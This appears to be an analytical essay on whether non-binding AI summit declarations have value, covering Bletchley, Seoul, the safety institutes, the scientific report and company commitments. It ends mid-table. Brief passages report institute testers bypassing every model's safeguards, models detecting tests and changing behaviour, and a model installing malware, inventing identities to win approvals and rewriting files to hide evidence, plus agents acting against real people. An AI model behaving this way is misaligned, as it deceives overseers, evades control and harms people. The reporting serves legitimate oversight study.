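# Do AI summit declarations without enforcement have value, and what should they be judged against?

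## What summit declarations are, and what they should be measured against

Since November 2023, governments have met about once a year for international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). Presidents, ministers, company executives and researchers attend, and the governments end by endorsing a declaration, in which they state shared views or intentions without taking on legal duties. A government that later ignores the declaration faces no penalty. Critics call the declarations empty words and the meetings photo opportunities. Defenders reply that the alternative was no meeting at all. The two sides mostly agree about what the declarations contain but disagree about what to compare them with, and few people on either side say which comparison they are using.

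Four summits have taken place, and Switzerland is preparing a fifth.

| Dates | Host and place | Summit | Main texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom, Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments (by companies) |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair, Paris | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
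| 18–19 February 2026 (dates on the declaration) | India, New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland, Geneva | Geneva AI Summit | None yet |

The number of countries behind each declaration varies widely. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed one text, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed another the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The reported count for New Delhi changed over time. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the public broadcaster's News On AIR, gives 88 countries and international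 organisations, while *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian government portal Vikaspedia, gives 91.

### Binding force, enforcement and monitoring

A treaty is an agreement that states intend to be legally binding between them. The 1969 Vienna Convention, which sets out the rules for treaties between states, covers any written international agreement governed by international law, whatever its title. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* lists four requirements: the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, they had the power to make treaties, international law governs the agreement, and the agreement is in writing. Governments put the AI summit texts in writing and had the power to make treaties, but they did not intend to create legal rights and duties.

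A document's title is weak evidence of that intention. Diplomats often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are stating aspirations, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992. But the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, which Britain and China made in 1984, is a treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not binding at first, but parts of it may have since become binding as customary law, the rules that states come to accept as law through their practice.

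Lawyers are still working out what to call international agreements that are not legally binding. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, has a project on the subject, and its drafting committee settled on a provisional definition in 2026. The committee's chair, Fife (2026), reported in *Non-legally binding international agreements* that an agreement of this kind "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The words "as such" are deliberate. Some members pointed out that a non-binding text can still affect how a treaty is interpreted, and can have binding effects under a participant's own national law.

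Binding force is also separate from enforcement and monitoring, which people tend to assume come with it. A promise is binding if it creates a duty under international or national law, whether or not anyone can make the promiser perform it. Enforcement means that a party that breaks its promise is penalized or loses some benefit. Monitoring means that someone checks and reports on whether the parties are keeping their promises, with or without penalties.

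An agreement can be legally binding, monitored or enforced without being all three. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced a legally binding Framework Convention on AI. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, an article for the think tank Carnegie Europe, calls the convention legally enforceable, but then observes that it lacks a robust mechanism for reporting on compliance or for enforcement. The second description is the accurate one. Governments could also arrange monitoring without any legal duty, by promising to publish certain test results every year and paying a small secretariat to list who had done so. Nor does enforcement require a treaty with the states whose companies it targets. After the New Delhi summit, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist writing in Mint proposed that middle powers such as India, Brazil and Canada make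 access to their markets conditional on measurable safety commitments. An AI company that refused would lose customers, regardless of what the US or China had signed.

### Four complaints that need different evidence

Critics of the summits usually make four claims together, but any of them could be true while the others are false.

One criticism of summit declarations is that they bind nobody. Csernatoni calls the whole landscape of voluntary codes and high-profile gatherings a "governance spectacle", in which symbolic gestures hide the need for enforceable rules. She is right that the declarations are not legally binding, and the hosts never claimed they were. But that would make them worthless only if governments kept no promises except those the law obliges them to keep, which nobody can establish by reading a declaration. Csernatoni does not hold this view in its strict form either,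 since she grants that voluntary commitments play a crucial role in the early stages of regulating a new technology.

Another complaint is that the texts are too vague to check, and the wording of the Bletchley Declaration supports it. The governments "resolve" to do something four times, and five times they add "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Their central undertaking on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on its risks. It is hard to say what would break that commitment, because a government that did nothing could answer that no action had been appropriate. A few items are easier to check, such as whether the governments met again in 2024, as they said they looked forward to doing.

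Martha Bennett, an analyst at the advisory firm Forrester, told The Next Web (2023) that the countries at Bletchley would not have agreed to the text if it had contained meaningful detail on how to regulate AI. This is her judgement, not an account from the negotiations, but it is plausible. It confirms that the text was thin, but it also implies that those countries would not have accepted a detailed one. A critic who accepts her point can therefore no longer complain that the same 28 should have signed something stronger. Bennett's own examples of policies with more substance were the EU's AI Act, the US executive order on AI and the code of conduct of the G7 group of rich democracies. Each came from a single jurisdiction or a small group, so any better alternative to the declaration is more likely to be found at that scale.

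Critics also say that nobody acts on the declarations. The columnist in Mint put this most bluntly, writing that dozens of countries can sign such language without changing anything, and that the summits keep convening while "nothing moves". Bennett's forecast, made on the day of the Bletchley Declaration, was narrower. She predicted that it would have no real impact on how governments regulate AI, but added that the signal of willingness to cooperate was important and that people would have to wait and see whether action followed. Her forecast covered only regulation. A declaration could also lead governments to hire scientists or share test results without changing any law, and a fair test has to look for that kind of action too.

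The last complaint is that declarations take the place of something better, which for Csernatoni means binding rules. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told The Next Web that Bletchley's focus on losing control of AI distracted from job automation, discrimination and environmental damage. Lewis Liu, who ran a machine-learning start-up, feared that the largest companies were using the summit to set the terms of debate and freeze out competitors. This is the most serious complaint, because displacing a good law does damage, while a text that binds nobody, that nobody can check and that nobody acts on only wastes time. It is also the hardest to prove, because the critic has to identify an alternative that lost staff, money or political support to the summit. None of these three named a bill or a negotiation that stalled because ministers were busy at Bletchley.

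### Martin's defence of Bletchley

The most careful case for the first summit came from Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who attended its first day. He made it the following week in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He began by conceding that the declaration was thin on detail, that worries about the dominance of great powers and very rich companies were legitimate, and that the prime minister's decision to interview Elon Musk in public was silly. He thought even the word "summit" may have been a mistake, because it led people to expect a legally binding text when the event was really a conference.

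Martin argues first that an early conversation about AI was worth having, because governments failed to hold one about internet security a generation ago. He quotes Vinton Cerf, who co-wrote one of the internet's basic protocols, as saying that the designers did not imagine people would deliberately abuse the network, and he sees today's cyberattacks as the result. Second, nobody else was about to convene such a conversation. Britain did not win the summit in a bidding contest, so its summit did not displace a better one. Third, deadlines make bureaucracies act, and Martin counts the big technology companies as bureaucracies here. He suggests that the United States may have been responding to such a deadline when it published its most detailed AI policy on the eve of the summit. Further meetings due in South Korea and France would set more deadlines.

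The argument depends mostly on the step about alternatives. That step is a good reply to critics who compare Bletchley with an imaginary summit at which the same governments signed a treaty. But "better than nothing" is a low bar, which almost any meeting clears if it does no harm. The alternative to Bletchley was also not nothing, since the EU was already writing its AI Act and the G7 had its own process under way. Martin's analogy with the Olympics shows that no other host wanted this event, but not that the officials, experts and political capital that went into it had no other use.

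Martin's own essay contains the basis for this objection. He writes that the real issue in the debate about AI risk is how to divide "finite effort", and gives a cautionary example from his own field. Governments worried in good faith about a "Cyber 9/11" or a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". They put effort into a threat that hardly materialised and gave too little attention to the ordinary software flaws behind data theft and extortion. Martin uses this example to caution against hype about existential risk, but it also applies to summits. A summit that is harmless in itself can still leave the world worse off by using up attention that another approach needed.

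Some evidence suggests that the Bletchley summit did not drain attention from the field. The British government told Parliament that it had launched an AI Safety Institute as part of the same effort. The institute is a state body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. A summit that brings new staff and money into a field increases the attention available to it, so critics who say Bletchley reduced that attention need to show where.

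The other two steps are weaker than they appear. The internet had no summit like Bletchley and later suffered cyberattacks, but this does not show that such a summit would have prevented them. Cerf described a failure of foresight among engineers, and a communiqué from ministers might not have changed the protocols. As for deadlines, the timing of the American policy fits Martin's account, but the White House may have been planning to publish that autumn anyway and chosen a convenient week. Telling the two apart would take testimony or documents from inside the administration, and Martin cites none.

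His defence has also weakened over time. In 2023 the alternative to Bletchley may well have been no meeting. By 2026 the summits had become a series with hosts lined up in advance, and Swissinfo has reported that the United Arab Emirates will follow Switzerland in 2028. Once a meeting is going to happen regardless, the realistic alternative to a weak summit is the same summit with a different agenda, so the host can no longer justify its choices by saying the alternative was no summit.

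### Four standards, and what fails under each

Much of the quarrel comes down to which yardstick people hold up. Four are in use.

Some people measure a summit against the ideal outcome. Csernatoni wants summits to lead to binding international agreements, and she faults both Bletchley and Seoul for stopping short of a binding agreement to pause high-risk AI development. Under this standard, anything less than an enforceable treaty is a failure. This keeps the goal in view and stops hosts from presenting a photo opportunity as progress. But every AI summit so far fails the standard equally, so it cannot help anyone tell a useful declaration from a useless one. It also ignores whether the parties would ever have signed the ideal text.

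A second standard is the host's own promises. Britain published objectives for Bletchley and afterwards reported to Parliament on each of them. By this standard, a summit fails if the host announced a result and did not deliver it. The test is fair and fairly easy to apply, but the host chooses the objectives and usually judges whether they were met. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, which almost any two-day meeting on the subject would do. The aims for Geneva are looser still. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the meeting is to strengthen dialogue among governments and others under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the host can meet that aim just by holding the conference.

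By Martin's standard, a declaration fails if the world is no better afterwards than it would have been without the summit. This is the first standard that measures a declaration's effect. Its drawback is that nobody can observe the world without the summit, so the counterfactual is always an estimate. The standard can also pass a summit that was worth less than the work it displaced, as the example of diverted effort shows.

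That leaves the feasible alternatives, which are the other courses the parties could have taken at the time, each weighted by its chance of agreement. A declaration fails under this standard if some other use of the same effort would probably have achieved more. The critic has to say what the alternative was, who would have had to consent, and how likely they were to do so. A modest text that the necessary governments would have signed therefore counts for much more than a stronger one they would have refused. Recent events show how much this weighting matters. In September 2026, 22 states signed a declaration in New York that proposed an international monitoring body for AI, modelled on the nuclear one. Neither the United States nor China signed, as the Romanian site DCNews reported in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

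The same summit can fail or pass depending on the standard used. In *What AI Summits Are For*, published just before the New Delhi summit, the policy writer Anton Leicht expected the meeting to achieve little by the standard of the binding treaties and global safety rules that many had hoped for in 2023. He still considered it worth attending because countries without frontier AI companies could learn what was coming and strike narrow deals there. Both judgements may be correct. Whether a declaration was worth making depends on how it compares with the feasible alternatives, because those are the options governments actually have. Making that comparison first requires comparing the declaration with having no summit.

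### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between keeping a promise and changing an outcome. Suppose ten governments sign Pledge A, to test AI models before release, and nine of them do it. Eight of those nine had already planned testing programmes and would have run them without the pledge. Ten governments also sign Pledge B, which is harder to keep. Four keep it, and only one of them would have done the same without the pledge. A third option is a binding treaty that would get eight governments to act when they otherwise would not, but there is only a one-in-ten chance that governments agree to it.

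The effect of each pledge is the number of governments that act with it minus the number that would have acted without it. The treaty's expected effect is its effect if agreed multiplied by the chance of agreement, assuming a failed negotiation achieves nothing.

| | Governments that act | Would have acted anyway | Effect | Chance of agreement | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge A | 9 | 8 | 1 | Already agreed | 1 |
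| Pledge B | 4 | 1 | 3 | Already agreed | 3 |
| Treaty | – | – | 8 | 1 in 10 | 0.8 |

Pledge B changed the conduct of three governments and Pledge A changed that of one, although A had the higher compliance rate. Ninety per cent of A's signatories did what they had promised, compared with 40 per cent of B's, so a newspaper that reported compliance would probably call B a failure. Scholars of treaties use "depth" to mean how far an agreement requires its parties to depart from what they would have done anyway, and Pledge A was shallow. Governments readily sign shallow promises and easily keep them, so researchers have to correct for this selection before they can attribute any effect to an agreement.

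The treaty is by far the best text, but at these odds it has the lowest expected value. It would match Pledge A at a chance of one in eight (12.5 per cent) and Pledge B at three in eight (37.5 per cent). These figures give people a way to debate the complaint about displacement. If signing Pledge B destroyed all hope of the treaty, the pledge did net harm only if the treaty had stood a better than 37.5 per cent chance. The threshold is much lower for a shallow promise like Pledge A, so the critics are more likely to be right about emptier declarations.

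Governments may not have to choose between the pledge and the treaty. If they can sign Pledge B and keep negotiating, and the treaty would replace the pledge once agreed, the expected effect is (0.9 × 3) + (0.1 × 8) = 3.5, which is higher than for either course alone.

Real cases are messier in at least two ways. The example counts every government equally, but in AI, one signatory that is home to several frontier companies may matter more than the other nine. The column for what would have happened anyway also contains invented numbers, which in a real case would have to be estimated. If the true figure for Pledge A were between six and eight, its effect would be between one and three, and it might be as good as Pledge B. An honest estimate of effect will often be a range like this.

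### Five questions for any declaration

Anyone can put the following questions to a summit text, whether it concerns AI, human rights, nuclear material or the climate.

1. **What did the parties promise?** The answer comes from the text: who undertook to do what, by when, whether the promise was binding, and how deep it went.
2. **Could anyone check it?** This depends on the precision of the wording and on whether some person or body had the job, and the access, to monitor what the parties did.
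3. **What did they do?** Here the evidence is the record of conduct after the meeting, which gives the rate of compliance and nothing more.
4. **What would probably have happened otherwise?** Plans that predate the summit, the behaviour of similar countries that did not sign, and testimony from participants all help. The difference between this answer and the record of conduct is the effect.
5. **What else could they have had, and at what cost?** A critic should name the alternative and estimate its chance of agreement. A defender should count what the summit consumed, including the attention of the few officials in each government who understood the subject.

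## The Bletchley Declaration of 2023

The governments at Bletchley agreed on much more about the dangers of AI than about what to do. In the declaration, which the UK government published on the first day of the summit, they accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people deliberately misuse them or because the models don't act as humans intend. They added that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

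According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a House of Lords committee in 2018 thought many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and the real risks "far more mundane". In 2023, Britain got 27 other countries to endorse a much graver view in the Bletchley Declaration.

The declaration's commitments are more limited, and only some can be checked. The governments resolved to cooperate through existing forums and future summits, to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, and to keep a global dialogue going. Their agenda combined a shared scientific understanding of the risks with policies that each country would write for itself. They also said that companies developing frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but the companies were not parties to the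 declaration.

| What the governments wrote | What would break it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| They look forward to meeting again in 2024 | No meeting that year | They met in Seoul in May 2024 |
| They will broaden cooperation to further countries | No new country joins | New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| They will support an "internationally inclusive" research network | No network, or one that leaves out major signatories | A network of institutes without China; a scientific report with China |
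| They will develop "relevant public sector capability" | Unclear, since the text sets no minimum | Several governments set up testing bodies |
| They will build risk-based policies | Almost nothing, since approaches "may differ" by country | Any policy at all would count |

The governments gave nobody the job of checking whether they followed the declaration. It contains neither of the summit's best-known results, the AI safety institutes and the scientific report. Both appear in the chair's summary, which the UK government issued on the second day. By then the countries had agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and a smaller group of countries and companies had agreed to government-led testing of new models before release. These results came from the summit rather than the declaration, although the report does carry out the declaration's promise of shared science.

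### Why the American and Chinese signatures mattered

Ritchie and colleagues describe the text as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. The British government made the same point in the first line of its press release, reproduced in the trade body ADS's *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration* (2023). Most of the companies that build frontier models are based in those two countries, and only their governments have direct authority over them. Britain has little leverage of its own. Ritchie and colleagues write that it lacks America's influence over the industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight. Without the American and Chinese signatures, the declaration would have come mostly from countries that use the technology but do not control it.

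An American or Chinese official who wants to discuss loss of control with the other side can also point to a sentence that both governments accepted in the declaration. But the sentence required neither government to do anything, and it is hard to find conduct that followed from it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #82*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the two countries began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House. That dialogue began almost three years after Bletchley and came out of a bilateral summit, so it is weak evidence of the declaration's influence. The clearer benefit is that China joined the scientific report from the start and has stayed with it.

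### What was already under way before the institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) explains that the British, American and Japanese institutes have no regulatory powers. Their main work is evaluation, which means giving a model tasks to find out, for example, how much it would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

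The British AI Safety Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the institute in November. The funding therefore came before the summit, and even before the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the summit in June. Other governments also had something to build on.

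| Government | Already under way before the summit | Institute | What the summit plausibly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Taskforce with about £100 million | November 2023 | A new name, a launch date and companies' promises of access |
| United States | Executive order on AI, signed two days before the summit | November 2023 | Perhaps the timing and the form |
| Japan | Leadership of the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI | February 2024 | Probably the model to copy |
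| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, funded in 2022 | Designated in May 2024 | A new role for an existing centre |
| European Union | Plans for an AI governance body from 2021 | AI Office, early 2024 | Little or nothing |

The American case is the hardest to judge. President Biden's executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and the US institute was set up under it. The White House had known about the summit for nearly five months, long enough to speed up work on the order, but that does not confirm Martin's suggestion that the summit acted as a deadline.

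Araujo and colleagues judge that the British process leading up to Bletchley "heavily influenced" all three early institutes, but their brief does not cover why institutes emerged. They also observe that both of the first two summits were key occasions for countries to announce news about institutes. This is consistent with summits making governments act, but also with governments holding back announcements they were going to make anyway. In the chair's summary, the British government describes its institute as an "initial contribution" to the new collaboration. That shows how the host wanted people to see the institute, but not what would have happened to the taskforce without a summit.

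The international network has a clearer link to the summits. Governments agreed at Seoul in May 2024 to form it, and it first met in San Francisco that November. By 2025 members were running joint tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Governments could have set up such a network without a summit, but they would have needed another occasion to agree on it and several similar institutes to connect. China was not a founding member. A Chinese AI Safety Network exists, but Araujo and colleagues found that it lacked strong links to the government.

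### What the British institute does in 2026

The companies took time to provide the access they had promised. Politico reported in April 2024 that many developers had not yet let the institute test their most advanced models before release. By 2026 such testing had become fairly routine. A Cabinet Office spokesperson, quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, said in September that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. In October the AI minister confirmed that the institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

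The institute has published many of its findings. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute's testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tried, but finding a general way past one model's safety rules took them several hours, compared with minutes for its predecessor.

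In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and once people have done so, its developer loses most of the ability to monitor and restrict its use that it would have with a closed model. If the result holds, governments have perhaps half a year after a new cyber capability appears in a closed model to prepare for its arrival in open ones.

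Other tests have shown models taking actions nobody asked for. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software during one exercise, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions and then rewrote files to hide the evidence. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. The AI Security Institute has also had a serious failure of its own. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident, which staff had reported in August, in which agents under test took sustained action against real people outside their task. The two accounts may describe the same test. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most of the work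 at the end of September.

This research now reaches the British prime minister. On 30 November 2026 Downing Street published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The institute warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee the same day and said he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. The institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. No G20 government has to agree to any of this, but Burnham was using the "public sector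 capability" that the 2023 declaration called for when he cited his own officials' tests to argue for an international agreement.

The institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, and this weakness showed in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, though the institute said in a letter that month that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Either way, Bletchley's most practical result depends on the goodwill of a few American companies and on their government not objecting.

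### New names and changed remits

Both founding governments have since taken the word "safety" out of their institute's name. Britain went first, in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the AI Security Institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said its staff were scientists and that deciding what counts as discrimination was not their job. He said they would still study how AI could undermine human control, which was the main concern in 2023.

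The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Its new tasks included helping companies write voluntary standards, looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and guarding against overregulation by other countries, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It still had to test models for risks to national security. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The next month the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation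 and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

Both bodies have outlived the governments that created them, though those governments' successors had no legal duty to keep them. An organisation with staff, a budget and technical skills is useful to a new government in a way that a predecessor's declaration is not, but the new government also decides what the organisation is for.

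### The scientific report

The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the state of the science of frontier AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it, with an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and an interim update followed that October. The second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

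More than 100 independent experts, rather than governments, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of a panel that "provided technical feedback only" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The report endorses no particular policy, and a government that backs it accepts it as a fair basis for discussion without committing itself to anything.

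The 2026 edition covers what general-purpose models can do, what harm they might cause and how well safeguards work. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), by the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, highlights that some models can now detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. This directly affects the institutes, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently once in use.

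The United States had backed the first edition of the report but declined to back the second. TIME's newsletter issue *AI could reshape clinical trials and the business of pharma* says that 30 governments and international organisations signed, including China, the UK and the EU. According to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), Bengio confirmed that US officials had commented on earlier drafts before declining to sign the final one, and he called the refusal "largely symbolic". The newsletter presents the refusal as part of a pattern, since the Trump administration had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. That may be right, but TIME found it unclear whether the administration objected to the report or to international cooperation in general.

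The refusal matters for judging the declaration, although Bengio is right that it did not change the report's content. A shared scientific understanding was the first item on the agenda that all the signatories accepted in 2023, and the country with the most frontier companies stopped supporting the main effort to produce one. It faced no penalty. The report still came out because it depended more on experts and a sponsor than on any one government's signature.

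The report is easier to attribute to the summit than the institutes are. The British government commissioned it there as the host's own project, and the participating countries agreed there to nominate the panel. The closest thing to a substitute is the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa and which released a preliminary report in July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). If the UN would have set up its panel anyway, Bletchley gave governments a shared assessment about a year and a half sooner, and one more focused on safety. The gain could be larger, because the earlier report may have made the UN panel's work easier.

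It is much less clear whether the report has changed any decisions. Bengio told TIME that opinion and theory drove the debate in late 2023 and that the discussion is now "much more mature". He is well placed to know, but he is judging his own work, and new incidents and more capable models would have advanced the debate anyway.

### The meetings that followed

The summit series is the result most attributable to Bletchley, which was its first meeting. The history also supports the view that nobody else was about to hold a similar summit. In 2018 the Lords committee proposed that Britain host a global summit on AI by the end of 2019, but Ritchie and colleagues point out that this happened only in 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed governments. Still, other countries were capable of hosting one, since the Netherlands and South Korea had hosted a conference on military AI in February 2023.

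More meetings are useful only if they achieve something. Before the New Delhi summit, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that he expected no treaties there, but that such events help governments coordinate informally. The participants at Bletchley had set themselves a more demanding standard. The chair's summary lists eight subjects for future summits, including putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing, requiring developers to prove certain models safe before deploying them, and having governments test models during training. The hosts changed the agenda after 2024, so later summits did not necessarily continue this work.

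### The objection about present harms

Days before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations and experts, including the Trades Union Congress, sent Sunak an open letter. They argued that the event focused on speculative future dangers and left out the workers and communities AI was already affecting, for example through automated hiring and firing or biased profiling by police.

Britain replied in the chair's summary, which reported that participants said work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms, and that many wanted governments to tackle both with the same urgency. The summary also described an institute that would explore everything from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. Civil society leaders were among the roughly 150 people who attended, and the Royal Society and other bodies had held discussions beforehand.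 Britain and its partners also announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa.

The reply is logically correct, because a government can study two things at once. But the critics were worried about priorities, and their concern was partly justified when Britain removed bias from the institute's work fifteen months after the summit. Ministers could reasonably defend that 2025 decision by saying that other regulators deal with discrimination and that a small technical team does better with a narrow task, but this is a different position from the one Britain offered its critics in 2023.

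Others doubted that the institute was needed, since it might slow innovation or duplicate companies' existing tests. The concern about duplication now looks fairly weak, because Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. A more lasting worry is its dependence on the companies it tests, a criticism Araujo and colleagues recorded in 2024.

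### The five questions applied to Bletchley

The parties promised cooperation, shared science and another meeting. None of these promises were binding, and most committed the parties to little. An outsider could check whether the next meeting took place, whether new members joined and whether a research network existed, but not whether any government had acted adequately on the risks.

The signatories kept the promises that can be checked, with two gaps. The network of institutes began without China, and the United States withdrew its support from the scientific report.

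Bletchley's effect is clearer for some results than for others. There is high confidence that the summit series, and the report in its present form, would probably not exist without it. For the British institute, the effect was smaller and confidence is moderate, since the taskforce already had its money and would probably have gone on testing models, perhaps with less access and a lower profile. The spread of similar bodies to Japan and elsewhere probably owes something to Bletchley, but the evidence is mostly resemblance and timing. The evidence on the American institute does not allow a confident answer either way. There is also no good evidence yet that any of these results has made AI safer, which is harder to show than that an institute or a report exists.

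The participants at Bletchley discussed stronger rules but put them off, which suggests that a binding text had little chance that week. A British law was a more realistic alternative. Britain could have given its institute a legal right to test models sold in the country without any other government's consent, though American companies might have responded by keeping some models out of Britain. A government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most powerful models but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025, and in November 2026 the institute still had no power to compel access. Britain could have both held the summit and passed the law, so the lack of a law counts more against British policy than against the declaration.

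## The company safety commitments made at Seoul in 2024

On 21 May 2024, six months after Bletchley and on the opening day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations that build AI models had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the government added further names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began, and the total is now 20.

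Every company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's policy on which model capabilities would be too dangerous and what the company will do when a model nears them. This is the easiest of the summit promises to test, because anyone can check whether and when each company published its framework.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policies, contains eight numbered commitments. Companies agree to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also agree to explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds and what they will do if a model crosses one. If no safeguards can bring the risk back below the thresholds, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or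 system at all".

The companies promised to publish a framework by a fixed date, but their promise to stop applies only when a model crosses a threshold. Each company chooses the threshold, runs the assessment and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Home governments give input "as appropriate". The text also allows a company's approach to "evolve in the future" if it publishes its reasons.

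### Who published a framework

When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, gave each of the 16 original signatories a letter grade and recorded whether it had publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Six had, four had partly done so and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In a press release, The Midas Project (2025) named Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten that had not fully complied. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, so a company could apparently publish something on every component and still have a poor framework.

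Later counts use a simpler criterion and include any company that has published a framework for severe risks. METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of these companies, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) put the total at 12 in December. Citing the same list, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published the framework they promised.

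| Evidence up to | Who counted | Companies covered | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
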